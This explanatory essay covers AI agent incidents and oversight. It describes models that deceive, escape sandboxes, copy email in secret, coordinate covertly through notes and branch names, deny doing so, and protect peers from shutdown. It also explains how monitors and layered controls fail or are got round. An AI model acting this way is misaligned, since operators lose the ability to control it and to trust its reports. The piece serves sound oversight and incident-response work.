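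Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's habit, but it has a plausible partial explanation. Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, where the thought "this isn't real" is true. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes of one broad kind, it used that thought to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. It released the version without those tasks because staff found it more usable, but now calls leaving them out a mistake.

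### How much a denial or an admission is worth

One can put a number on how far a report should move an investigator. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent coordinated with others. Somebody asks it, and it denies it. The denial matters only to the extent that innocent agents deny more often than guilty ones do. Bayes' rule expresses this with odds:

new odds of guilt = old odds × P(report | guilty) / P(report | innocent)

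The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the report is worthless, however sincere it sounds.

Suppose innocent agents deny coordinating 99 per cent of the time and guilty ones 90 per cent. Among 900 innocent and 100 guilty agents, 891 innocent and 90 guilty agents would deny it, while 9 innocent and 10 guilty agents would not.

| Answer | Guilty | Innocent | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
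| Denies it | 90 | 891 | 9% |
| Admits it | 10 | 9 | 53% |

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is colluding, and that when asked, 10 per cent of colluding agents and 1 per cent of innocent ones would admit to it. A denial lowers the suspicion only slightly, to about 9 per cent, while an admission raises it to about 53. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry will appear whenever nearly all agents deny it. Lindsey's model showed a similar pattern, since it almost never reported a thought that wasn't there and usually failed to report one that was.

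How the investigator asks can change the ratio. If pressure makes innocent agents admit guilt 5 per cent of the time and has no effect on guilty ones, the ratio for an admission falls from 10 to 2, and the suspicion rises only to about 18 per cent. Anthropic found that it often got a different answer to an open question such as "What's going on?" than to a pointed question about the internet.

### Alarming claims

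The table also shows that an admission isn't proof, since nine of the 19 agents that admitted coordinating were innocent. If only one agent in 1,000 had coordinated, an agent that made the same admission would have about a 1 per cent chance of being guilty.

An agent that says something frightening about itself may only be retelling a familiar story, as with the rebellious posts on Moltbook. People are often less sceptical of such statements because they assume nobody would invent such a thing about themselves.

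Accusations by other agents need the same scepticism as self-reports. After Ash's reset, an unrelated agent put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password and deleting it without permission. According to Shapira and colleagues, the researcher who had shared the password had asked Ash to delete it, and the email containing it was still there.

Fear can also affect the people in charge. The same researchers once thought two of their agents were in an endless conversation, and an owner panicked and took one down. Someone later noticed that a human user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

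An admission is much more valuable when it contains details that an innocent agent would be unlikely to know. An agent can easily say "I worked with the others" whether or not it did. If it says "The login agent left me a note in this folder at two in the morning", the investigator can look for the note and, if it is there, rely on it instead of the agent's word.

### Training models to confess

If agents that misbehave rarely admit it, developers can try to train them to. OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, as Manas Joglekar and colleagues describe in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, it is asked for a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated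 can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI put the average chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess at 4.4 per cent. This is impressive, but the average includes cases in which the model behaved well and had nothing to confess, so it understates how often misbehaviour went unconfessed. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of the tests, it hid or missed 22 per cent of its misbehaviour.

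OpenAI attributes many of the failures to confusion, since a model can't confess to breaking a rule it doesn't know it broke. Mythos 5 would be a hard case because a model that has convinced itself that its target is simulated could honestly report no violations. The method also needs a grader that can recognise an honest confession. If a model cheats so well that the grader misses it, training will reward a false report of no violations as honest.

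Still, if the admission rate of guilty agents rose from 10 to 78 per cent and innocent agents still admitted 1 per cent of the time, an admission would raise a 10 per cent suspicion to about 90 per cent, and a denial would lower it to about 2 per cent. Confession training could thus make denials informative, provided that the rates hold for agents in real use and for the kind of misconduct in question, but the published tests did not cover 1,200 agents on a message board.

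### When candour helps

Agents' ordinary candour has already helped. Greenblatt found the July agents' reasoning invaluable. Anthropic found that its offline monitor would have caught the internal model only because the model recorded in writing the harm it was doing. The monitor found nothing suspicious in the actions alone.

With Mythos 5, the stated reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A sensible operator would run the monitor with and without the reasoning and look closely at any run where the verdicts differ. The agent's reasoning could then raise suspicion, but it couldn't by itself clear actions that the monitor had flagged without it.

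### What somebody else can check

A status report is the easiest kind of self-report to check, as long as someone looks at the result itself. In Ash's case, asking the agent again would have produced the same false answer, but a glance at the provider's website showed that the report was false.

Investigators can compare an agent's answers to direct questions with logs that the agent couldn't alter. If it denies contact with other agents, for example, the logs can show whether it read a note in the package store. If no log covers the subject, investigators can ask about it in several ways and compare the answers. Contradictions show that at least one answer is unreliable, but an agent could also give the same false answer each time.

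Stated reasoning needs an experiment, and an experiment needs the model. Anthropic owns its models and could rerun them from any point. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods. (The report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November is a separate piece of work about the pace of its research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.)

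METR could not rerun the July agents in this way, so its finding that most of them mainly wanted information about the scorer rests on another model's reading of what they wrote. The agents may well have been telling the truth, but Anthropic's first account of Mythos 5 rested on the same kind of evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data.

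An agent's beliefs and intentions can be checked only indirectly, through the behaviour they should produce. If the library agent changed the billing records because it took them for a test copy, it should stop doing so when the records are clearly labelled as live. The company can restore the records in a sandbox, rerun the agent fifty times with the label and fifty times without it, and count how often it makes the change in each case. If the label makes no difference, the agent's explanation was wrong, whether or not it was sincere.

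## How are the three combined, and who asks for them?

To rerun its library agent, the company needs a sandbox, a reliable record of what the agent does, and enough doubt about the agent's explanation to think a rerun worthwhile. The precautions therefore support one another. Operators also hope that when one precaution misses something, another will catch it, which is less likely if they fail for the same reasons.

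### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a sandbox, a monitor and checks on agents' claims each let through 10 per cent of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, 0.1 per cent of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose a single fault disables all three layers 5 per cent of the time. At least 5 per cent of attempts will get through, about fifty times as many. If s is how often the shared fault occurs and q is how often each layer fails without it, then

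share that gets past all three = s + (1 − s)·q³

The table assumes that each layer alone still misses 10 per cent of attempts, so q is about 5.3 per cent when s is 5 per cent.

| Arrangement | Attempts that get past every layer |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared fault | 0.1% |
| Three layers, shared fault 5% of the time | 5.01% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same fault | 5.00% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer without it | 0.50% |

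The company has to test the layers together to find the shared fault, because each layer tested alone misses 10 per cent of attacks whether or not the fault exists. It could stage 200 harmless imitations of an attack, spread over many nights, and try each one on every layer, even if an earlier layer would have stopped it. About ten would get past all three layers if they share the fault, and probably none would if the layers are independent.

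OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, reasoning that a group of agents must then get around all of them at once. But agents that leave notes for each other may be able to get around them one at a time. Suppose three barriers each fail on one attempt in ten. If an agent has to beat all three in a single attempt, the group will need about 1,000 attempts on average, but if the agents can keep their progress and pass it on, they will need only about 30, or ten for each barrier.

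That calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. An operator who treats every blocked attempt as an incident can stop the group long before the thirtieth attempt. But Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that when an agent didn't get the information it requested, OpenAI sometimes took this as a sign that the agent had failed to get out, although its requests had reached outside services.

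### Faults that layers share

The login that OpenAI's agents shared weakened two layers of protection, the barrier between agents and the logs meant for telling them apart. By 19 July, agents had also read the credentials of the network monitoring tool.

Precautions can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in exercises built by one partner, and Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of protection in them, the configuration of the environment. If a company buys its sandbox, logs and monitor as one product, a bad update may break all three at once.

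If the same model serves as agent and monitor, the two share blind spots and perhaps loyalties. SOFX's *AI models secretly schemed to prevent each other from being shut down* describes research in which models protected other models, for example by inflating a peer's score or disabling its shutdown. The researchers argue that the models' reasons may matter less than the result, since human oversight fails either way. A monitor from another developer should help but would not rule out collusion, since the vending-machine cartel may have included models from three companies.

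Most alerts end up with the same few people. If the staff on call believe that hacking tests always look alarming, having more independent monitors page them makes little difference.

### One deployment from start to finish

Suppose the software company wants its login, library and billing agents to work unattended every night. Before building anything, it checks that every task is possible with the tools provided. Anthropic now asks the outside organisations that test its unreleased models to make the same check, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies when a barrier fails, but a description may turn out to be false, as it did for Mythos 5.

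The company next isolates the agents. Each gets its own microVM, no internet access, and a login that opens only its own part of the package store. Because the three agents need to share code, the company gives them one repository and one task board, and records everything that passes through either.

The company then tests the isolation. Anthropic recommends that the model first look for flaws in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The company instructs the model to stop and report if it gets out. Since that would be a self-report, the company also puts a file in the outer sandbox that only an escaped agent could open. It runs many copies at once and counts contact between any two as an escape.

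The logs go to an account that neither the agents nor the staff who run them can change. They record the exact time of each action, which METR lacked in July, and every request the sandbox refused.

A model from a different developer reads each transcript, once with the agent's reasoning and once without. A separate program tracks only measures such as failed requests, new files and the length of branch names across all three agents, without reading the transcripts. If either monitor stops working, the agents stop too. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that three American agencies now recommend a shutdown policy for cases where monitors fail or have been tampered with.

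On the fourth night, the login agent can't find a test file. It can't request the file through the store, so it writes the request into the name of a code branch, which the other agents can read. The billing agent finds the request and adds the file to the branch. The sandboxes don't prevent this, because the agents are supposed to share the repository. The monitor that reads transcripts doesn't flag the odd name or the harmless file. But the counting program reports that branch names have grown to four times their usual length, and the company pauses all three agents.

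In the morning, both agents report in their summaries that they worked alone, but the repository's log shows a request at 02:10 and a reply at 02:25. The company doesn't have to decide whether the agents lied, because it never relied on the summaries. It supplies the missing file, restricts branch names to ticket numbers, and replays the night's record to see whether the transcript monitor would now catch the exchange.

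The company can do all this because it runs every agent involved, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call singular governance. If the billing agent also dealt with a supplier's agent on a shared platform, the company could monitor only its own agents and would need an agreement with the supplier for the rest. On the open internet, it might not even know whose agent it was dealing with.

### The stand-down drill

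The company's response depended on a pause that worked, and OpenAI's failed in September. When an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. But the automatic kill switch failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

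A stand-down drill is meant to expose such a fault beforehand. Homeland Security Newswire defines it as a test of whether an agent told to stop has lost access to all systems and stopped all activity. It advises organisations to withhold system access until agents pass, and to run the drill on agents working as a team.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives a practical version for telecoms companies. An employee asks an agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone else then checks, without accepting a green light on a dashboard as proof, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, any tasks the agent had delegated were cancelled, and the logs recorded it all.

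For the software company's three agents, the drill needs two more steps. The billing agent may have scheduled a job for 3 a.m., so the company has to keep watching until after then. The agents may also have left notes or passwords behind, as OpenAI's agents did in July, when later agents used old key material to regain control of the store, so the company should start a fresh agent in the same environment and see whether it resumes the old work.

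The drill is a better test of the switch than of the agents, because an agent that recognises a drill might comply and still resist a real order to stop. The switch should therefore work from outside, by cutting off credentials and network access, so that it doesn't need the agents' cooperation.

### What is asked, and with what force

By December 2026 the law bound developers in fairly general terms. Nearly everything specific to groups of agents was advice or a promise.

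| Who asks | For what | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California and the European Union | Published safety frameworks or risk assessments, and reports of serious incidents | Binding on the developers covered |
| NIST, the NSA and CISA | Ten practices for handling agent incidents | Voluntary |
| Reserve Bank of India | Power to suspend a model, including a kill switch | Draft guidance |
| Leaders of Norway and Finland | Mandatory testing before release | Political declaration |
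| OpenAI | A safety case for its own training runs | Self-imposed |
| Anthropic | Sealed, tested and monitored environments at outside evaluators | A request, backed by control over access to its models |
| METR | Access for independent investigators | Companies may refuse |

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

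OpenAI's September incident shows how this can work. In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company said its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring "would detect attempts that succeeded". The incident disproved the first assumption, so the argument for continuing no longer held. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and carried out further attacks of its own on the system.

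The second assumption also turned out to be weak. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services by the same route, and that its monitors had underrated the severity of some of these cases. The sandbox and the monitor had therefore failed on some of the same cases. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent such contact on its own, and it won't return the model involved to training.

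A safety case is useful because it makes a company write down what it is relying on, so everyone knows when to stop. But OpenAI wrote this one and also judged when the case had failed. An outside reader might have asked earlier whether both assumptions depended on someone having considered DNS.

### Access for outside investigators

On 28 July, METR set out what it would need to find the root cause of a serious incident. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR would like ablations, in which developers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. All this could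 take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower inquiries could publish the basic facts first.

These terms go well beyond what METR and Redwood got for the July incident. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* praises the investigators but calls OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wants investigators to have the same kind of access as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, along with editorial independence. If companies won't grant it, the commenter says, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

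Companies have granted some access since. According to METR's list of publications, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and in October reported several new vulnerabilities. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March, and both exercises depended on an invitation from the company. Testing a layer of precautions before the next incident may be more useful than a better account of the last one.

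### Official guidance and legal duties

The most detailed official advice is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for civilian cyber defence. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order directed federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", so the wording doesn't mean that the agencies think superintelligence has arrived.

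The agencies advise developers to limit communication between agents "to intended channels to prevent unauthorized coordination". They also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. Other practices include testing the controls, running drills, and placing canaries, which are tripwires that reveal when agents exceed their limits. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that people should verify the key facts after an incident, and models from outside the agent's own family should cross-check them.

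The definition of an incident covers significant uninstructed actions that undermine an operator's controls, even if nobody outside is harmed, so a secret message board could qualify before it led to an attack. The agencies define near-misses separately. But they count actions caused by an "adversarial source", such as a malicious prompt, as instructed. It isn't clear how this applies to an agent that joined in July because another agent's message persuaded it to. The agent that wrote the message was plainly acting without instructions, so the incident as a whole would still count.

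Binding requirements come from laws that address AI risk more broadly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply with the EU rules. Neither Act specifies how to separate agents from one another.

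These duties may also apply less fully to internal research than to products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both laws, covers released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The July attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) says that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, so those practices depend on the company's willingness to continue them.

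Elsewhere, governments were still proposing rules or developing test methods. The Hindustan Times reports that India produced draft guidance for banks and other regulated firms in June, and that the Norwegian and Finnish leaders called in September for systems that fail safety tests to be barred from the market. The UK AI Security Institute has joined counterparts from countries including Japan, Kenya and Canada in a third exercise to develop common ways of testing agents. A shared method would make results comparable but wouldn't oblige any company to run the tests.

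### Should alignment training come first?

Anthropic says that containment and monitoring can catch a dangerous action but don't address why the model took it. If training produces agents that cheat, an operator has to stop every copy every time, whereas better training might remove the problem at its source. Anthropic has some evidence for this. A model it deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating attacked simulated systems outside its sandbox. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less in the same simulations. During the freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic also flagged over 10 per cent of its training environments as faulty.

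It is hard to know whether the repair worked. The Hindustan Times quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as writing that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Corrective training can also have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious prompts.

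A developer also needs the right diagnosis before it can train a fault away. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment, and that researchers who looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic made the opposite mistake with Mythos 5, whose behaviour it first explained too charitably. Either way, investigators need trustworthy records and a safe place to rerun the model. Containment and monitoring should therefore come before training, even if training does more good in the end, because a company can test a barrier now but can't yet test a model's motives with much confidence.

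### Are ordinary safeguards enough?

OpenAI measured a hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure when it used its production harness and system prompt. This suggests that the July agents were dangerous mainly because they lacked the protections customers get.

The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that the tendency "can drop" this far, without giving the rates before and after. It names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. It also does not say whether the agents in the test could read messages from other agents, although such messages drew hundreds of agents into the attack. Even a hundredfold drop may leave enough agents to start an attack, since in July a single agent found the flaw that others then exploited. If 2 per cent of 30,000 agents would break into a system, the safeguards would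 reduce their number from 600 to six.

OpenAI doesn't claim that the safeguards solve the problem for research, where tests of hacking ability run without some of them. Product safeguards also won't catch every misuse of legitimate access, such as when a consumer agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking.

Some security engineers think the alarm is exaggerated. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, says in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that his team saw similar breakouts in 2019. An early agent on a co-founder's home network found a sound card's control page, looked up the default password on the web and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let it go further. Antani says that the leading labs' "fear-mongering" makes practitioners roll their eyes.

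He is right that escapes are old, and that changing default passwords and fixing firewalls would prevent many of them. But his example involves one agent and two familiar mistakes, so it doesn't address the concern about hundreds of agents that share what they find, or about previously unknown software flaws.

### What teams of agents would lose

OpenAI also says that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". Anthropic's group of 45 agents found many vulnerabilities that agents working separately had missed, so an operator who cut every link between agents would lose that benefit.

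The agencies' advice doesn't require that. An operator can provide one channel, record it, and close the others. In many cases, the agents don't need to communicate at all. Each ExploitGym agent, for example, had its own task and was supposed to solve it alone, so perfect separation would not have hindered the test and would have made its scores more meaningful.

The harder problem is that giving agents an official channel may encourage them to use unofficial ones, as OpenAI believes its collaboration tool did. OpenAI plans more training and testing on how agents should respond to messages from unverified channels. Until it reports results, it is safer to keep agents with strong teamwork training away from shared services during tests they are meant to take alone.

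### Advice or law?

Voluntary measures have had some effect. In September, OpenAI halted development for the second time in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The Hindustan Times therefore goes too far when it describes AI companies as routinely calling for a slowdown and never seeming to follow through. Advice is also quick to write and revise. The three agencies published theirs less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, and expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. A law that prescribed a particular sandbox might be out of date before it took effect.

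The ten practices are advice, but the National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which could matter in contracts, insurance and lawsuits.

Still, a company that pauses voluntarily can resume at any time, and its competitors need not pause at all. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. The American government seems unlikely to impose one soon. President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

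The case for binding rules is strongest where a company's interests conflict with other people's and the technology hardly matters, as with preserving records, admitting investigators and warning victims. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the American guidance leaves the people affected dangerously exposed. The guidance recommends notifying them, but victims can't enforce a voluntary practice. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public drug spending got into an Australian government health portal and opened non-public files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the government 30 days later, on 10 September.
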